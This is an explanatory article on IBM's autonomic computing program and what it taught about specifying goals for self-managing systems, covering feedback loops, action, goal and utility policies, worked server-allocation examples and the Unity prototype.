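# What autonomic computing learned about specifying goals for self-managing systems

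## The autonomic computing program and how its systems worked

Autonomic computing was a research program that IBM launched in 2001 to build computer systems that manage themselves. A human administrator would set objectives, such as how quickly a website should respond, and software would configure, tune and repair the system to meet them. The program was named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat, breathing and body temperature without conscious effort. Because how these systems behave depends on the objectives people give them, the program was also a practical study of how to specify goals for machines.

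### The launch and the complexity crisis

Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president for research, first presented the idea in a speech to the National Academy of Engineering at Harvard University, almost certainly in March 2001. *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (Ganek and Corbi, 2003) gives the date as March 8 and adds that IBM's server group introduced its own self-management project, eLiza, a month later. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) also gives March. Jeffrey Kephart, an IBM researcher who helped run the program, later gave October instead in *Autonomic Computing* (2011), a slide lecture on the program's first decade. October was when the program launched publicly. According to eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing* (2001), Horn was due to address a conference of technology executives in Scottsdale, Arizona, on October 15 and to issue a manifesto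 along with the speech.

In that manifesto, IBM's *autonomic computing*, Horn argued that complexity had replaced chip speed as the main obstacle to progress in the industry. Some operating environments contained more than 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers. A single server could have hundreds of configuration choices, and companies were connecting thousands of servers to one another and to the internet. Horn cited an estimate that supporting a billion people online would take more than 200 million IT workers, close to the population of the United States. Horn thought hiring would not solve the problem anyway, because interconnected systems required decisions faster than people could make them. As a precedent, Horn pointed to automatic telephone switching, which AT&T adopted in the 1920s and which let the network grow without a proportional increase in switchboard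 operators.

Ganek and Corbi reported that companies were spending a third to a half of their IT budgets on preventing crashes or recovering from them, and that administration made up 60 to 75 percent of the cost of owning a database. Many of their figures came from market analysts and software vendors, and IBM was selling the remedy, so the figures are more useful as signs of what the industry worried about than as measurements. Operator error caused about 40 percent of system outages, a figure that bears directly on the case for self-management. Ganek and Corbi blamed these errors on systems too complicated to understand and on the pressure to decide within seconds.

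Horn acknowledged that making administrators' work simpler meant building more complex systems, with the complexity hidden from view. Horn also distinguished the project from artificial intelligence, arguing that the industry did not need thinking machines, only ones that could maintain themselves. Kephart and Chess were a little less sure of the boundary. They ended their paper by asking whether anyone could meet the challenge without fully solving the AI problem, and answered that they believed so, given time and patience.

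### Four aims

The IBM manifesto listed eight characteristics of an autonomic system, including knowledge of its own components and adherence to open standards. IBM soon reduced the list to four aims, which became the standard description of the field.

A self-configuring system installs and sets itself up according to high-level instructions about what its owners want, and the rest of the system adjusts when a new component arrives. A self-optimizing system keeps looking for better performance or lower cost, mainly by tuning its own settings. A large database of the time had hundreds of settings, and few people knew how to set them well. A self-healing system detects, diagnoses and repairs faults in hardware and software. A self-protecting system defends against attacks and against failures that cascade from one component to the next. *A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann,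 2008) also counts protection against users accidentally deleting important files as self-protection.

Kephart and Chess illustrated the third aim with an imaginary accounting system that installs an upgrade of five software modules. Within minutes, its automatic tests find wrong output in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic component then checks the dependencies between modules and the log files, works out which of the three modules caused the errors, and sends a report to a human developer. All of this happens without human intervention, but someone has to specify beforehand what correct output looks like. Each of the other aims needs a similar standard. For example, someone must decide what counts as better before a system can optimize.

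### One web server, five seconds at a time

The basic unit of IBM's design is the autonomic element, which consists of a managed element and an autonomic manager. The managed element is a resource such as a server, database, printer or application. The autonomic manager is software that monitors the resource through sensors, which report measurements, and controls it through effectors, which change its settings. *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing* (White, Hanson and colleagues, 2004) defines an autonomic element as a component responsible for managing its own behavior in accordance with policies. A policy is any instruction from people that governs the manager, and policies ranged from if-then rules to numerical utility functions.

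Sensors and effectors make a feedback loop possible. A controller measures a result, compares it with a target, adjusts its action and measures again. The IBM manifesto gives the example of a thermostat that switches a furnace on and off to hold a room at a fixed temperature. IBM's version of the loop has four steps. *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004), a lecture by one of the program's directors, defines them. The manager monitors, collecting details and organizing them into situations worth analyzing. It analyzes those situations to determine whether anything needs to change, plans by creating or selecting a course of action, and executes the plan. All four steps draw on a common store of knowledge, and engineers came to call the cycle MAPE-K, after the initials.

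*Managing Web server performance with AutoTune agents* (Diao, Hellerstein and colleagues, 2003) describes a real example of these steps, a manager for Apache, then the most popular web server. Apache handles visitors with a pool of worker processes, each serving one connection at a time. Its two most important settings are MaxClients, which caps the number of workers, and KeepAlive, which sets how long a worker holds a connection open while waiting for the visitor's next request. Raising MaxClients increases processor and memory use. Raising KeepAlive lowers processor use because more workers sit waiting.

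Suppose an administrator wants a server's processor 50 percent busy and its memory 60 percent full. Diao and colleagues tried to reach these targets by hand. They started with MaxClients at 100 and KeepAlive at 2, which left both readings far from the targets, and after several tries they settled on 400 and 10. When they then added requests for dynamic pages, which the server must generate each time, both readings moved away from the targets again, and an administrator would have had to start over.

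Their manager got its knowledge first, in a test phase. One program swung the two settings up and down in a wave pattern, recorded what happened to processor and memory, and fitted a simple model to the data. A linear model of this type has the form

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k)

where x(k) holds the processor and memory readings at step k, u(k) holds the two settings, and the matrices A and B contain the numbers that the program estimates. In words, the next readings depend on the present readings and the present settings. A second program used the model to derive a control rule by a textbook method, linear quadratic regulation, which finds the rule that minimizes a weighted sum of squared misses and squared control effort. A third program applied the rule to the live server.

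Once running, the manager follows IBM's cycle. Every five seconds it monitors the server, reading, say, 65 percent processor use and 60 percent memory use. It analyzes the readings by comparing them with the targets and finds processor use 15 points too high. It plans by feeding the gap into the control rule, which produces a new pair of settings. A longer KeepAlive will lower processor use, but it also tends to lower memory use because fewer new visitors can connect, so the rule may raise MaxClients slightly to compensate. The manager executes the plan by writing both values to Apache, which the team had modified to accept them without a restart. Five seconds later it measures again, and the new readings include the effect of its last change, so the loop corrects for an imperfect model and for changes in visitors' behavior. Diao and colleagues tested the manager under changes of workload,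 server capacity and business objectives and found it effective, though on a testbed with artificial traffic.

Administrators ultimately care about the service level, meaning performance as users experience it, rather than how busy a processor is. Companies often promise customers a certain service level in a service-level agreement, such as response times under one second. Diao and colleagues acknowledged this but controlled processor and memory use instead, because response time is harder to measure. It is observed on the visitor's side of the connection, so measuring it takes an extra probing station, which adds load to the server and can return stale or inaccurate numbers. Processor and memory use are easy to read on the machine itself, and an administrator who leaves some capacity spare can usually expect good response times. The manager therefore controlled a proxy for the real goal,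 and a person had to know how the two were related. The choice of targets, 50 and 60, depended on business needs, and the team left the question of how to make it outside the scope of their paper. The administrator set these targets, while the system's designer set the weights in the control rule, which also expressed preferences.

The cycle does not require a mathematical model. In Telford's simplest example, the manager watches the logs for a report that an application has stopped, checks that a certain service is still running, and restarts the application, all under one written policy. Telford also arranged managers in layers, where an upper manager translates business goals into narrower goals for the managers below it, which adjust the machines. These lower elements were to have some independence. White and colleagues required every element to reject a request that would violate its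 policies or its existing agreements with other elements.

### The size of the program

IBM's research division created an autonomic computing department of about 20 people in 2002. *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2005) reported that at least 100 researchers across the company were by then working on the subject, and that it had been the focus of more than 20 workshops and conferences in two years. IBM also sought to involve universities. It announced a grant program at the launch and recruited an advisory board of eight academics and five industry experts in 2002. According to Kephart's later summary, the board's recommendations included demonstrating interest across the industry, "not just IBM hype".

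Huebscher and McCann recall that early critics dismissed autonomic computing as hype, a fashionable new label for older research into multi-agent systems. They set out to rebut the charge, but their own history shows that IBM had predecessors. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had been funding self-managing systems since 1997, beginning with battlefield radios that reroute messages as soldiers move. Its DASADA program of 2000 already had most of IBM's loop, with probes to monitor software and an engine to adapt it.

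Competitors followed within two years. In March 2003, Microsoft announced its Dynamic Systems Initiative, built around a System Definition Model, a description of a system that developers and operators would share (Microsoft, 2003). In May, Hewlett-Packard introduced its Adaptive Enterprise strategy, which Burt (2003) describes in *HP Launches Adaptive Enterprise Strategy* as a push to pool data center resources and add self-healing software. Both were commercial strategies with products attached, so they are decent evidence that the industry shared IBM's diagnosis but weaker evidence that it shared IBM's research agenda.

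IBM expected administrators to hand over control gradually, and Ganek and Corbi laid out five levels. At the basic level, staff look after each machine separately, and at the managed level they work from consolidated consoles. At the predictive level, the system recommends actions for staff to approve. At the adaptive level, it takes the actions itself, within service-level agreements, and at the autonomic level, business policies govern the whole operation. At each higher level, people make fewer decisions by hand, and the system depends more on what they wrote down in advance. In 2004 Telford judged that most customers were still adjusting settings and writing scripts.

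### Getting goals right, and coping when they are wrong

Kephart and Chess anticipated this. In a short passage on goal specification, they observed that people would still have to supply the policies and that a self-managing system would magnify the effects of any mistake in them. They identified two engineering tasks that followed from this.

One task is to make sure that people specify the right goals. Kephart and Chess expected goals to be complex, multidimensional and conflicting. Even the short instruction "maximize utility" requires someone to write a function that weighs many attributes against each other. They proposed developing better ways for people to express what they want, and thought psychologists would have to help design them, because an interface can ask too many questions or offer too few options for people to say what they mean.

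The other task is to make systems behave reasonably when their goals are wrong anyway. A system should protect itself from goals that are inconsistent, implausible, dangerous or impossible to achieve with the available resources. Kephart and Chess proposed that systems run extra checks on incoming goals and, if those checks failed, fall back on "deep-seated notions" of acceptable behavior. In some cases, such as an overload, the system would explain the problem to a human operator and offer alternatives.

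They did not say where the deep-seated notions would come from, and this matters for the web server. If an administrator asks for a combination of processor and memory use that no settings can produce, a check against the model will catch it. A typing slip that sets the processor target at 5 percent instead of 50 is harder to catch. The target is consistent and probably attainable, and a manager that accepted it would cut MaxClients until visitors could not connect. To reject it, the manager would need a notion that a web server ought to serve its visitors, and a person would have had to supply it.

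## Action rules, goals and utility functions

The Apache manager worked toward two numerical targets. Its administrator could instead have given it a list of rules, or a formula that puts a value on every possible outcome. Kephart and Walsh (2004) sorted policies into these three kinds in *An Artificial Intelligence Perspective on Autonomic Computing Policies*, and later writers, including Huebscher and McCann, adopted the classification.

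### States and actions

The framework uses two concepts from artificial intelligence, states and actions. A state describes the system at one moment as a list of quantities, such as response times, demand and the number of servers in use. An action, such as adding a server, takes the system from its current state to another. In the slide lecture *The Utility of Utility*, Kephart (2011) drew a system in state S with three possible actions, a1, a2 and a3, which lead to states σ1, σ2 and σ3 respectively. Each of these resulting states has a value.

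An action policy specifies the action directly, such as taking a2 in state S. A goal policy specifies a set of acceptable states, say σ1 and σ2, and the system has to find an action that leads to one of them. A utility function assigns a number to every state, and the system looks for the action that leads to the reachable state with the highest number. *Characterizing Problems for Realizing Policies in Self-Adaptive and Self-Managing Systems* (Balasubramanian, Desmarais and colleagues, 2011) traces the three kinds to a standard list of rational agents in AI: reflex agents (which respond directly to their present situation), goal-based agents and utility-based agents.

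White and colleagues give a typical action policy, which is to increase the processor share by 5 percent if response time exceeds two seconds. The matching goal policy is that response time must not exceed two seconds. It does not specify an action, so the manager may meet it by means other than adding processor share. In 2004 Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues noted in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems* that one common means was to restrict requests that the system could not serve well enough. This satisfies the goal but may not be what the person who set it wanted.

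Mathematically, a goal policy is a utility function that assigns 1 to acceptable states and 0 to all others. In 2005, Kephart therefore described utility functions as extensions of goal policies.

### Ten servers for gold and silver customers

Walsh and colleagues illustrated utility functions with a service that has gold and silver customers. They used a formula from queueing theory to plot the pairs of gold and silver response times that 5, 10 or 15 servers could deliver. For a fixed number of servers, a curve bounds the achievable pairs. Along it, gold customers get faster service only if silver customers wait longer. The numbers below are a separate illustration that uses the same kind of formula.

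Ten servers are available, and each can process 10 requests a second. The manager decides how many work for gold customers, and the rest work for silver. If a class of customers has n servers and sends d requests a second, its average response time in seconds is

RT = 1 / (10n − d)

The formula treats n servers as one fast machine. Response time rises steeply as demand approaches capacity, and once demand reaches capacity the queue grows without limit. In a quiet hour, gold customers send 30 requests a second and silver customers 25. In a busy hour, they send 45 and 36. The company wants response times of at most 100 milliseconds for gold and 200 for silver.

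Suppose the administrator writes two rules. One moves a server from silver to gold when gold's response time exceeds 100 milliseconds, and the other moves a server from gold to silver when silver's exceeds 200. In the quiet hour, with five servers each, gold's response time is 50 milliseconds and silver's is 40, so neither rule applies. In the busy hour, gold's rises to 200, so a server moves to gold. Silver's then rises to 250, so the server moves back, and it keeps moving back and forth until demand falls.

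Under these rules, the manager only measures response times and carries out instructions. But the rules' author has to know that the number of servers limits response time, that moving one server is a sensible step, and that the other class can spare it. If the bottleneck is instead a database that both classes share, the rule keeps taking servers from silver without making gold any faster. The author therefore has to predict the result of each action before the system runs. *Hybrid Planning with Receding Horizon* (2021) includes this prediction in its definition of a static policy, which maps states to actions using estimates made at design time.

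A goal policy for the same service consists of the two targets. Its author can ignore the servers, but the manager now needs a model, such as the formula above, to predict response times for splits it has not tried. In the quiet hour, four splits meet both targets, from four servers for gold and six for silver to seven for gold and three for silver. The policy gives no reason to prefer any of them, so a manager that starts with seven and three will keep that split. Silver customers then wait 200 milliseconds, three times as long as with six and four, and gold customers wait only 8 milliseconds less.

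In the busy hour, gold needs six servers and silver needs five, but the company has only ten, so no split meets both targets. Huebscher and McCann identified this as the main weakness of goal policies. When no desirable state is reachable, the system cannot tell which undesirable state is the least bad. Missing silver's target by 50 milliseconds counts the same as giving silver customers no service.

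To define a utility function, the administrator has to put a value on every pair of response times. Suppose the company earns one dollar an hour for each millisecond that gold's response time is under 200 milliseconds, and 40 cents an hour for each millisecond that silver's is under 400. It earns nothing for slower service in either class.

Kephart's lecture divides the rest of the work into steps. After eliciting a function U(S) of the service levels S, the designers build a model S(C, O), which predicts service levels from the settings the manager controls, C, and the conditions it can only observe, O. Substituting the model into the function gives the value of each setting,

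U′(C, O) = U(S(C, O))

and the manager chooses the C that makes U′ largest, and chooses again whenever O changes. Here C is the split of servers and O is demand. With only eleven possible splits, the manager can try them all. The table shows the most informative ones, with a last column for an administrator who had valued silver at 30 cents instead of 40.

| Hour | Servers, gold/silver | Gold response (ms) | Silver response (ms) | Both targets met | Value per hour, silver at 40 cents | Value per hour, silver at 30 cents |
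|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 4/6 | 100 | 29 | Yes | $249 | $211 |
| Quiet | 5/5 | 50 | 40 | Yes | $294 | $258 |
| Quiet | 6/4 | 33 | 67 | Yes | $300 | $267 |
| Quiet | 7/3 | 25 | 200 | Yes | $255 | $235 |
| Busy | 5/5 | 200 | 71 | No | $131 | $99 |
| Busy | 6/4 | 67 | 250 | No | $193 | $178 |
| Busy | 10/0 | 18 | No service | No | $182 | $182 |

At 40 cents, the best split is six and four in both hours. The function distinguishes between the four splits that the goal policy treated as equal, and the result in the busy hour is a sensible compromise. At 30 cents, the best split is the same in the quiet hour, but in the busy hour it gives gold all ten servers and cuts silver customers off. An administrator who wrote 30 instead of 40 by mistake would see no sign of the error until the first busy hour.

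A small error in the model does similar damage. If silver customers send 38 requests a second instead of 36, their response time on four servers is 500 milliseconds, not 250, and cutting them off yields higher utility even under the 40-cent function. So whoever writes a utility function doesn't need to understand servers but has to know the worth of every outcome, including ones that have never occurred. The manager needs numerical predictions over the whole range and an optimization method.

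### The argument for utility functions

IBM's researchers favored utility functions. In *Achieving Self-Management via Utility Functions*, Kephart and Das (2007) called them a "principled, practical, and general" way to represent objectives. The group's argument, assembled here from several of its papers, has five premises: administrators should state objectives in terms of service, not machinery; systems regularly face choices that goals leave open; one numerical scale can settle those choices; people can supply the numbers; and the system can predict outcomes well enough to find the best one.

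Autonomic computing was meant to let administrators work at a higher level, so there is a strong case for stating objectives in terms of service. Walsh and colleagues argued that rules defeat this purpose because they require intimate familiarity with low-level details. They made the same complaint about earlier work on utility. In 1968, for example, Sutherland proposed a futures market in which users would bid for computer time, so they had to price machine time rather than the service it provided. But this argument supports goals as well as utility functions, since people can write either in terms of response times. It also assumes that the system can measure the service, which the Apache team found hard to do.

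The table shows that goals leave choices open, but that doesn't mean the remedy has to be a full utility function. Walsh and colleagues mention softer versions of goals, such as minimizing the degree to which a system misses them. In the busy hour, six and four misses silver's target by 50 milliseconds, while five and five misses gold's by 100. Minimizing the total miss selects six and four, as does satisfying gold first and then doing the best for silver, and neither rule requires anyone to name a dollar figure. A defender of utility functions could rightly reply that adding up the misses treats a millisecond of gold's time as equal to a millisecond of silver's, which makes it a utility function with weights that nobody chose. Even so, an administrator may find it easier to check a crude measure than to invent a precise one.

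A utility function can still make distinctions that are too coarse. Kephart's lecture describes an attempt to save cooling energy in a data center. The utility function multiplied the value of the energy saved by 1 if every temperature sensor read below a limit, and by 0 otherwise, so one sensor over the limit scored as badly as ten, although most administrators would much prefer one. Kephart therefore replaced the step with a smooth curve.

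In 2005, databases, storage systems and workload managers all optimized themselves by separate criteria. A database might maximize the number of queries it answered even though the business cared much more about some queries than others. Kephart therefore proposed utility as a single scale, a "lingua franca" into which every component could translate its objectives. Money works well as the common unit when contracts fix payments and penalties, as in the case Walsh and colleagues considered. Kephart also hoped to include self-healing and self-protection in the utility function, but conceded that this required reasonable metrics for them. Without such metrics, nobody can weigh a slightly lower risk of a break-in against a slower response time.

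A utility policy does not always need numbers, however. White and colleagues allowed it to be a ranking of states, even an incomplete one. A ranking is enough for one manager choosing among outcomes it can predict with certainty, but the policy needs numerical values when outcomes are uncertain or when an arbiter has to add up values from several applications, as in IBM's Unity prototype.

The weakest premise behind utility functions is that people can supply the numbers, and advocates acknowledged this. Walsh and colleagues expected people to have difficulty expressing their utility for the parts of a large system. Kephart wrote in 2005 that utility functions would not be truly useful until researchers developed suitable interfaces and ways to find out people's preferences by asking questions or offering choices. The choice of function also matters. In one IBM project, which saved power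 by turning off unneeded servers, the team tried three functions. One always met the service-level agreements, one always maximized performance, and one accepted 10 percent worse performance for 10 percent less power. The lecture reports power savings of up to 65 percent without a breach of the agreements, but it also reports that the results depended significantly on which function the team used.

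Goal policies and utility functions both require a predictive model. For a goal policy, the model only has to be accurate enough to predict which side of a limit an outcome will fall on, while a utility function also requires the distance from that limit. Kephart listed the obstacles to such prediction in 2005. Models have to keep adjusting to noisy, changing conditions with little data. Large databases had several hundred adjustable settings, and a learning algorithm could not train fast enough until someone cut these to one or two dozen. A live system can also do little trial and error, because its users expect it to work from the start.

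### One task under a rule and a utility function

In *Reconfigurable Service-Oriented Architecture for Autonomic Computing* (2009), Calinescu had a manager divide a simulated server's processor between a premium and a standard service while demand for each rose and fell. The manager did this first under an action policy and then under a utility function.

Under the action policy, the manager checked each service every three seconds, starting with the premium one. It cut a service's share of the processor by 5 percentage points if the service was using less than 55 percent of that share, raised it by 5 points if use was above about 80 percent, and otherwise left it unchanged. This worked, but it depended on the gap between the two thresholds. When Calinescu set both to 80 percent, the shares swung widely, and they settled again once the gap was restored.

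The utility function was

U = Σ priority × min(1000, max(0, 2000 − RT))

where RT is a service's response time in milliseconds, the priority is 100 for premium and 10 for standard, and the sum runs over the services. A service thus earns full value at one second or faster and nothing at two seconds or slower. For its model, the manager used a table of response times that Calinescu had measured in the simulator at 920 combinations of demand and processor share.

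The two managers behaved much alike, but Calinescu judged the utility function somewhat better. It reached the right shares in one move, while the rule needed several, and it held them steady without a special gap. The managers differed most when premium demand peaked. The rule gave the standard service whatever capacity was left over. The utility-based manager cut the standard service to its minimum share of 15 percent, because the leftover capacity could not bring its response time under two seconds. Calinescu counted this as an advantage, on the grounds that such slow service was of no use to the business. That depends on accepting that a response after two seconds is worth nothing, and the formula assigned no value to the capacity that the cut freed.

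The experiment is decent evidence that a utility function can match a well-tuned rule. It is weaker evidence that one would do so in a working data center, because the model came from the same simulator on which Calinescu ran the test. Even in the simulator, the model left out requests already waiting in the queue, and the standard service recovered slowly after the peak. From experience with data centers, Calinescu thought that an experienced administrator could write a good function for a medium-sized application, given in-depth knowledge of the field and careful validation. Writing a utility function therefore still takes expertise, though of a different kind from what rules require. Calinescu considered the task much harder for large systems with conflicting objectives.

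### The case for simple rules

Rules were the norm when the program began. Kephart acknowledged that most existing research on policies concerned rules. In *A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing*, Tesauro, Chess and colleagues (2004) were surprised at how little known utility-based allocation was among people who managed real systems. Habit may explain part of this, but rules also have advantages, and Huebscher and McCann considered simplicity the biggest.

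An administrator can read a rule and say what the manager will do when the condition holds. After an incident, the administrator can explain every action from a log of which rules applied. With a utility function, explaining an action requires examining a model, a forecast and an optimization, and a mistake in any of them can produce the same bad decision. Rules also take little computation. Calinescu's rule engine used less than 1 percent of an ordinary processor, even though it evaluated the policy every three seconds. Walsh and colleagues noted that dividing resources among many applications to maximize total utility is generally an NP-hard problem. No known method solves every large case of such a problem quickly, though standard algorithms handle many practical cases.

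These advantages shrink as the number of rules grows. Each of the two rules for gold and silver is easy to understand, but together they send a server back and forth throughout the busy hour. Huebscher and McCann warned that such conflicts are hard to detect and sometimes appear only when the system is running. Writing the rules also becomes tedious in a complex system.

Balasubramanian and colleagues worked out when step-by-step choices are good enough by comparing action policies to a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly takes the step with the largest immediate gain. One of their cases is assigning resources to servers, where each resource can go to only one server. These constraints form a matroid, which means that any part of a permitted assignment is also permitted, and a smaller permitted assignment can always be extended with some element of a larger one. If each resource adds a fixed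 amount of value regardless of the others, the greedy algorithm finds the best assignment. If returns diminish, so that a resource adds less the more a server already has, the algorithm still achieves at least half the best possible value. If the values have neither property, the algorithm has no guarantee.

The gold and silver service is in the category without a guarantee. In the busy hour, the first five servers for gold earn nothing and the sixth earns $133, so returns do not diminish, and an algorithm that evaluates only the next server cannot detect the gain until gold already has five.

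In practice, designers combined these kinds of policy. IBM's Unity prototype allocated servers by utility functions but used simpler policies for tasks such as reserving a server for testing. Calinescu's utility-based manager also had a fixed rule that every service receive at least 15 percent of the processor. In the busy hour above, a similar rule reserving four servers for silver customers would have kept them online whether the administrator had written 30 cents or 40.

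## Allocating servers with utility functions in IBM's Unity prototype

In Unity, a small working data center at the Thomas J. Watson Research Center, IBM's researchers used the utility functions they had argued for. Several applications with fluctuating demand shared a pool of servers, and software decided how many servers each application got. People specified what good service was worth.

### The parts of Unity

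*Unity* (2004), by Chess, Segal and colleagues, describes a system in which every component, down to the single server, is an autonomic element. Each application has a manager, and a resource arbiter divides the servers among the applications. A policy repository stores the administrator's policies, including the utility functions. A registry lists the elements and where to find them, and sentinels check whether other elements still respond. The elements communicate only through published interfaces, and even the administrator's console has no privileged access.

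Each element started with little more than its role and the address of the registry. It looked up the services it needed, then retrieved the policies for its role from the policy repository. The designers wanted the repository to hold all the other information an element needed, but some policies had to be stored outside it. Each element needed a few default policies to use until a repository was running. The policy that set the number of repositories to run also had to be stored elsewhere.

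Unity could also repair itself to a limited extent. If a policy repository failed, a sentinel notified the arbiter, which started a replacement on a machine that had not hosted a failed copy.

### From response times to server counts

To decide whether to move servers, the arbiter requests estimates from each application manager of how well its application would do with each possible number of servers, from none to the whole pool. Walsh and colleagues worked out how a manager produces these estimates.

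As before, each manager combines a utility function with a performance model, but demand and the number of servers are now separate variables. The utility function, U(S, D), gives the value of service level S at demand D, and may also reflect factors such as the data center's reputation. The model, S(C, R, D), predicts the service level from the control settings C, the number of servers R and the demand. The control settings are those the manager can adjust by itself, such as how quickly it admits one class of customers relative to another.

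With the servers it already has, the manager chooses the settings that give the most value at current demand. To answer the arbiter, it runs nearly the same calculation for every number of servers it might have, using a forecast of demand, D′, because moving servers takes time:

Û(R) = max over C of U(S(C, R, D′), D′)

The result, Û(R), is a short list with one value for each number of servers. The arbiter collects a list from every manager and picks the allocation with the highest total:

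R* = argmax of Σ Ûi(Ri), where the Ri add up to the number of servers available

The arbiter receives only the lists, with no information about response times, contracts or what the applications do, so an administrator can add a new kind of application without changing the arbiter. The split also suits the different speeds of the two decisions. A manager can adjust its settings within seconds, but Walsh and colleagues expected the arbiter to take minutes, because a server has to finish its old work and may need new software before it can move to another application.

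The method assumes that the value of one application does not depend on how well the others perform, and that all the utility functions use a common scale. It also relies on accurate lists from the managers, because the arbiter has no way to check whether a manager's model overestimates the benefit of an extra server.

### Three servers by hand

Suppose a trading website and a batch job, a long computation with no one waiting for it, share three servers. Tesauro and colleagues gave the batch job in their 2004 account of Unity a value of 0 with no servers, 200 with one, 300 with two and 350 with three. The website's numbers below are invented, but its utility function has the same general shape as theirs, a smooth curve that falls from 1,000 for fast responses to 0 for slow ones, with its midpoint at 30 milliseconds:

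U = 1000 / (1 + e^((RT − 30)/3))

Let each server handle up to 80 requests a second, and let the servers share the demand D equally. The response time in milliseconds is then

RT = 1000 / (80 − D/R)

This example has no control settings to choose, so the manager only has to substitute the second formula into the first. At 70 requests a second, one server would take 100 milliseconds, which is worth nothing. Two servers would take 22 milliseconds, worth 930, and three would take 18, worth 984. The manager sends the arbiter the values for zero to three servers: 0, 0, 930, 984. The arbiter adds the batch job's value for the remaining servers and finds that the total is highest, at 1,130, with two servers for trading and one for batch.

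| Demand on trading (requests per second) | Midpoint of trading's curve | Trading 0, batch 3 | Trading 1, batch 2 | Trading 2, batch 1 | Trading 3, batch 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 ms | 350 | **1,266** | 1,192 | 995 |
| 70 | 30 ms | 350 | 300 | **1,130** | 984 |
| 150 | 30 ms | **350** | 300 | 200 | 248 |
| 150 | 40 ms | 350 | 300 | 200 | **902** |

At 150 requests a second, all three servers together would answer in 33 milliseconds. That is only 3 milliseconds past the midpoint, but the curve is so steep that the website's utility would be 248, less than the 350 from the batch job with the same servers, so the arbiter shuts the website down. The website has all three servers at 145 requests a second but none at 147. In the last row, the administrator has moved the midpoint to 40 milliseconds, and the arbiter gives all three servers back to the website.

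### The 2004 experiment

Walsh and colleagues ran almost this scenario on real machines. Two applications shared three servers, and a fourth machine ran the two managers and the arbiter. One application simulated an electronic trading platform. Each page request looked up a random customer's portfolio in a database and showed its current value. A statistical model of bursty web traffic reset the demand about every five seconds. The other application was a batch job with the values given above.

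The trading manager's performance model was a table of average response times, which the team had measured before the experiment with one, two and three servers at several levels of demand, for 15 minutes at each point. The manager interpolated between these measurements. The team held the control settings constant and used the current demand as the forecast.

The published run lasted 575 seconds. Demand was low at first, so trading earned nearly its full 1,000 with one server, and batch had the other two. When demand rose, the trading manager sent a new list showing that trading needed at least two servers to earn much, and the arbiter moved one from batch to trading. Demand then rose so high that even three servers could not bring the response time down enough to earn anything, and the arbiter gave all three to batch. After the peak, three servers were again worth nearly 1,000 to trading,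 so the arbiter moved them all back. As demand fell further, it returned the spare servers to batch.

Late in the run, the team changed only the trading application's utility function, replacing it in the policy repository with a gentler curve centered on 40 milliseconds. The manager recalculated its list, which now showed high value with fewer servers. At the next peak in demand, it reported that three servers would still provide some value.

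This run is good evidence that the mechanism works, and in particular that a person can change a running system's objective by editing one curve. But it is only one run, with no other allocation method for comparison.

### When trading lost every server

Walsh and colleagues reported that at the peak, no available number of servers could help the trading application, so all of them went to batch. This was correct by the stated function, since three servers were worth 350 to batch and nothing to trading.

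The curve fell from full value to zero within a few tens of milliseconds, a delay that most people loading a portfolio page would hardly notice. Calinescu's defense of a similar cutoff, that very slow service is no use to the business, could apply here too, but it is doubtful that the owner of a trading platform would have considered the service that slow. Users would notice if the page did not load at all, but the function gave a slow answer and no answer the same score, because its only input was the average response time and its lowest value was zero.

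In this run, the trading function also left out demand, although the method allows a service's value to depend on how many people are using it. The application therefore lost its servers when the most customers wanted to use it.

Keeping one server on trading would have lowered the total only from 350 to 300. Good trading service was worth 1,000, so even a small value for staying online, anything above 50, would have changed the decision, but nobody had entered one. A single server might not have helped much, since it would have been badly overloaded. An administrator might still have preferred to serve some customers, or to keep all three servers on trading and accept slow responses until the peak passed.

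*Model-Based and Model-Free Approaches to Autonomic Resource Allocation* (Das, Tesauro and Walsh, 2005) describes the IBM team's next experiments, which gave slow trading service a negative value, down to −100, and prohibited the arbiter "by fiat" from assigning trading zero servers. The paper does not explain the prohibition, which may have been a technical convenience, since the team's performance model does not work for zero servers. The prohibition matters, however, because the penalty alone would not always keep trading online. The team had five servers, worth −20, 8, 34, 58, 80 and 100 to batch as the number rose from zero to five. Suppose trading scores −100 however many servers it gets, including none. Without the prohibition, giving all five servers to batch yields a total of 0, while leaving one for trading yields −20. The penalty applies to both options and cancels out, so the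 arbiter would shut trading down just as before. The fixed rule prevents this, much like the minimum processor share in Calinescu's simulation.

### Learning what a server is worth

The performance model was the other weak point. It was a table of measurements, which is practical for three servers and one class of customer, but Walsh and colleagues expected this approach to become infeasible for anything much larger. *Utility-Function-Driven Resource Allocation in Autonomic Systems* (Tesauro, Das and colleagues, 2005) compared two replacements for the table on a five-server version of Unity.

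One was a model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. It treats each server as a separate line with random arrivals and random service times, and it estimates a server's speed from what the manager can observe. If the average response time is τ, the demand is λ and there are R servers, the speed of each is

μ = 1/τ + λ/R

Suppose two servers are handling 100 requests a second with an average response time of 25 milliseconds. Then μ is 40 + 50, or 90 requests a second. The manager can use this to predict that three servers would have an average response time of 1/(90 − 33.3) seconds, or about 18 milliseconds. A single server could not keep up. Speeds fluctuated in practice, partly because Java programs occasionally pause to clear unused memory, so the manager averaged each new estimate with the previous one.

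The other replacement was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error which choices lead to high reward. The learner had no model of servers or queues. It kept a table with 650 cells, one for each combination of 130 levels of demand and one to five servers, and each cell held an estimate of the long-run value of being in that situation. Every 2.5 seconds it observed the utility U that the application had just earned and adjusted the cell it had been in by

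ΔQ = α [U + γQ′ − Q]

Here Q is the old estimate, Q′ is the estimate for the situation that came next, α is the learning rate, and γ is the discount factor for future value. The learning rate began at 0.2 and shrank over time, while γ was set at 0.5. If a cell holds 140, the application earns 80 and the next cell also holds 140, the estimate rises by 0.2 × (80 + 0.5 × 140 − 140), or 2 points. The arbiter chose a random allocation 10 percent of the time so that the training data covered enough different situations.

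To help the learner, the team started its table from a sensible guess, that value falls steadily as demand per server rises. Each update also moved neighboring cells slightly toward a pattern in which value rises with more servers and falls with more demand. When the team started the table from random values instead, the learner reached a similar table after a comparable amount of training.

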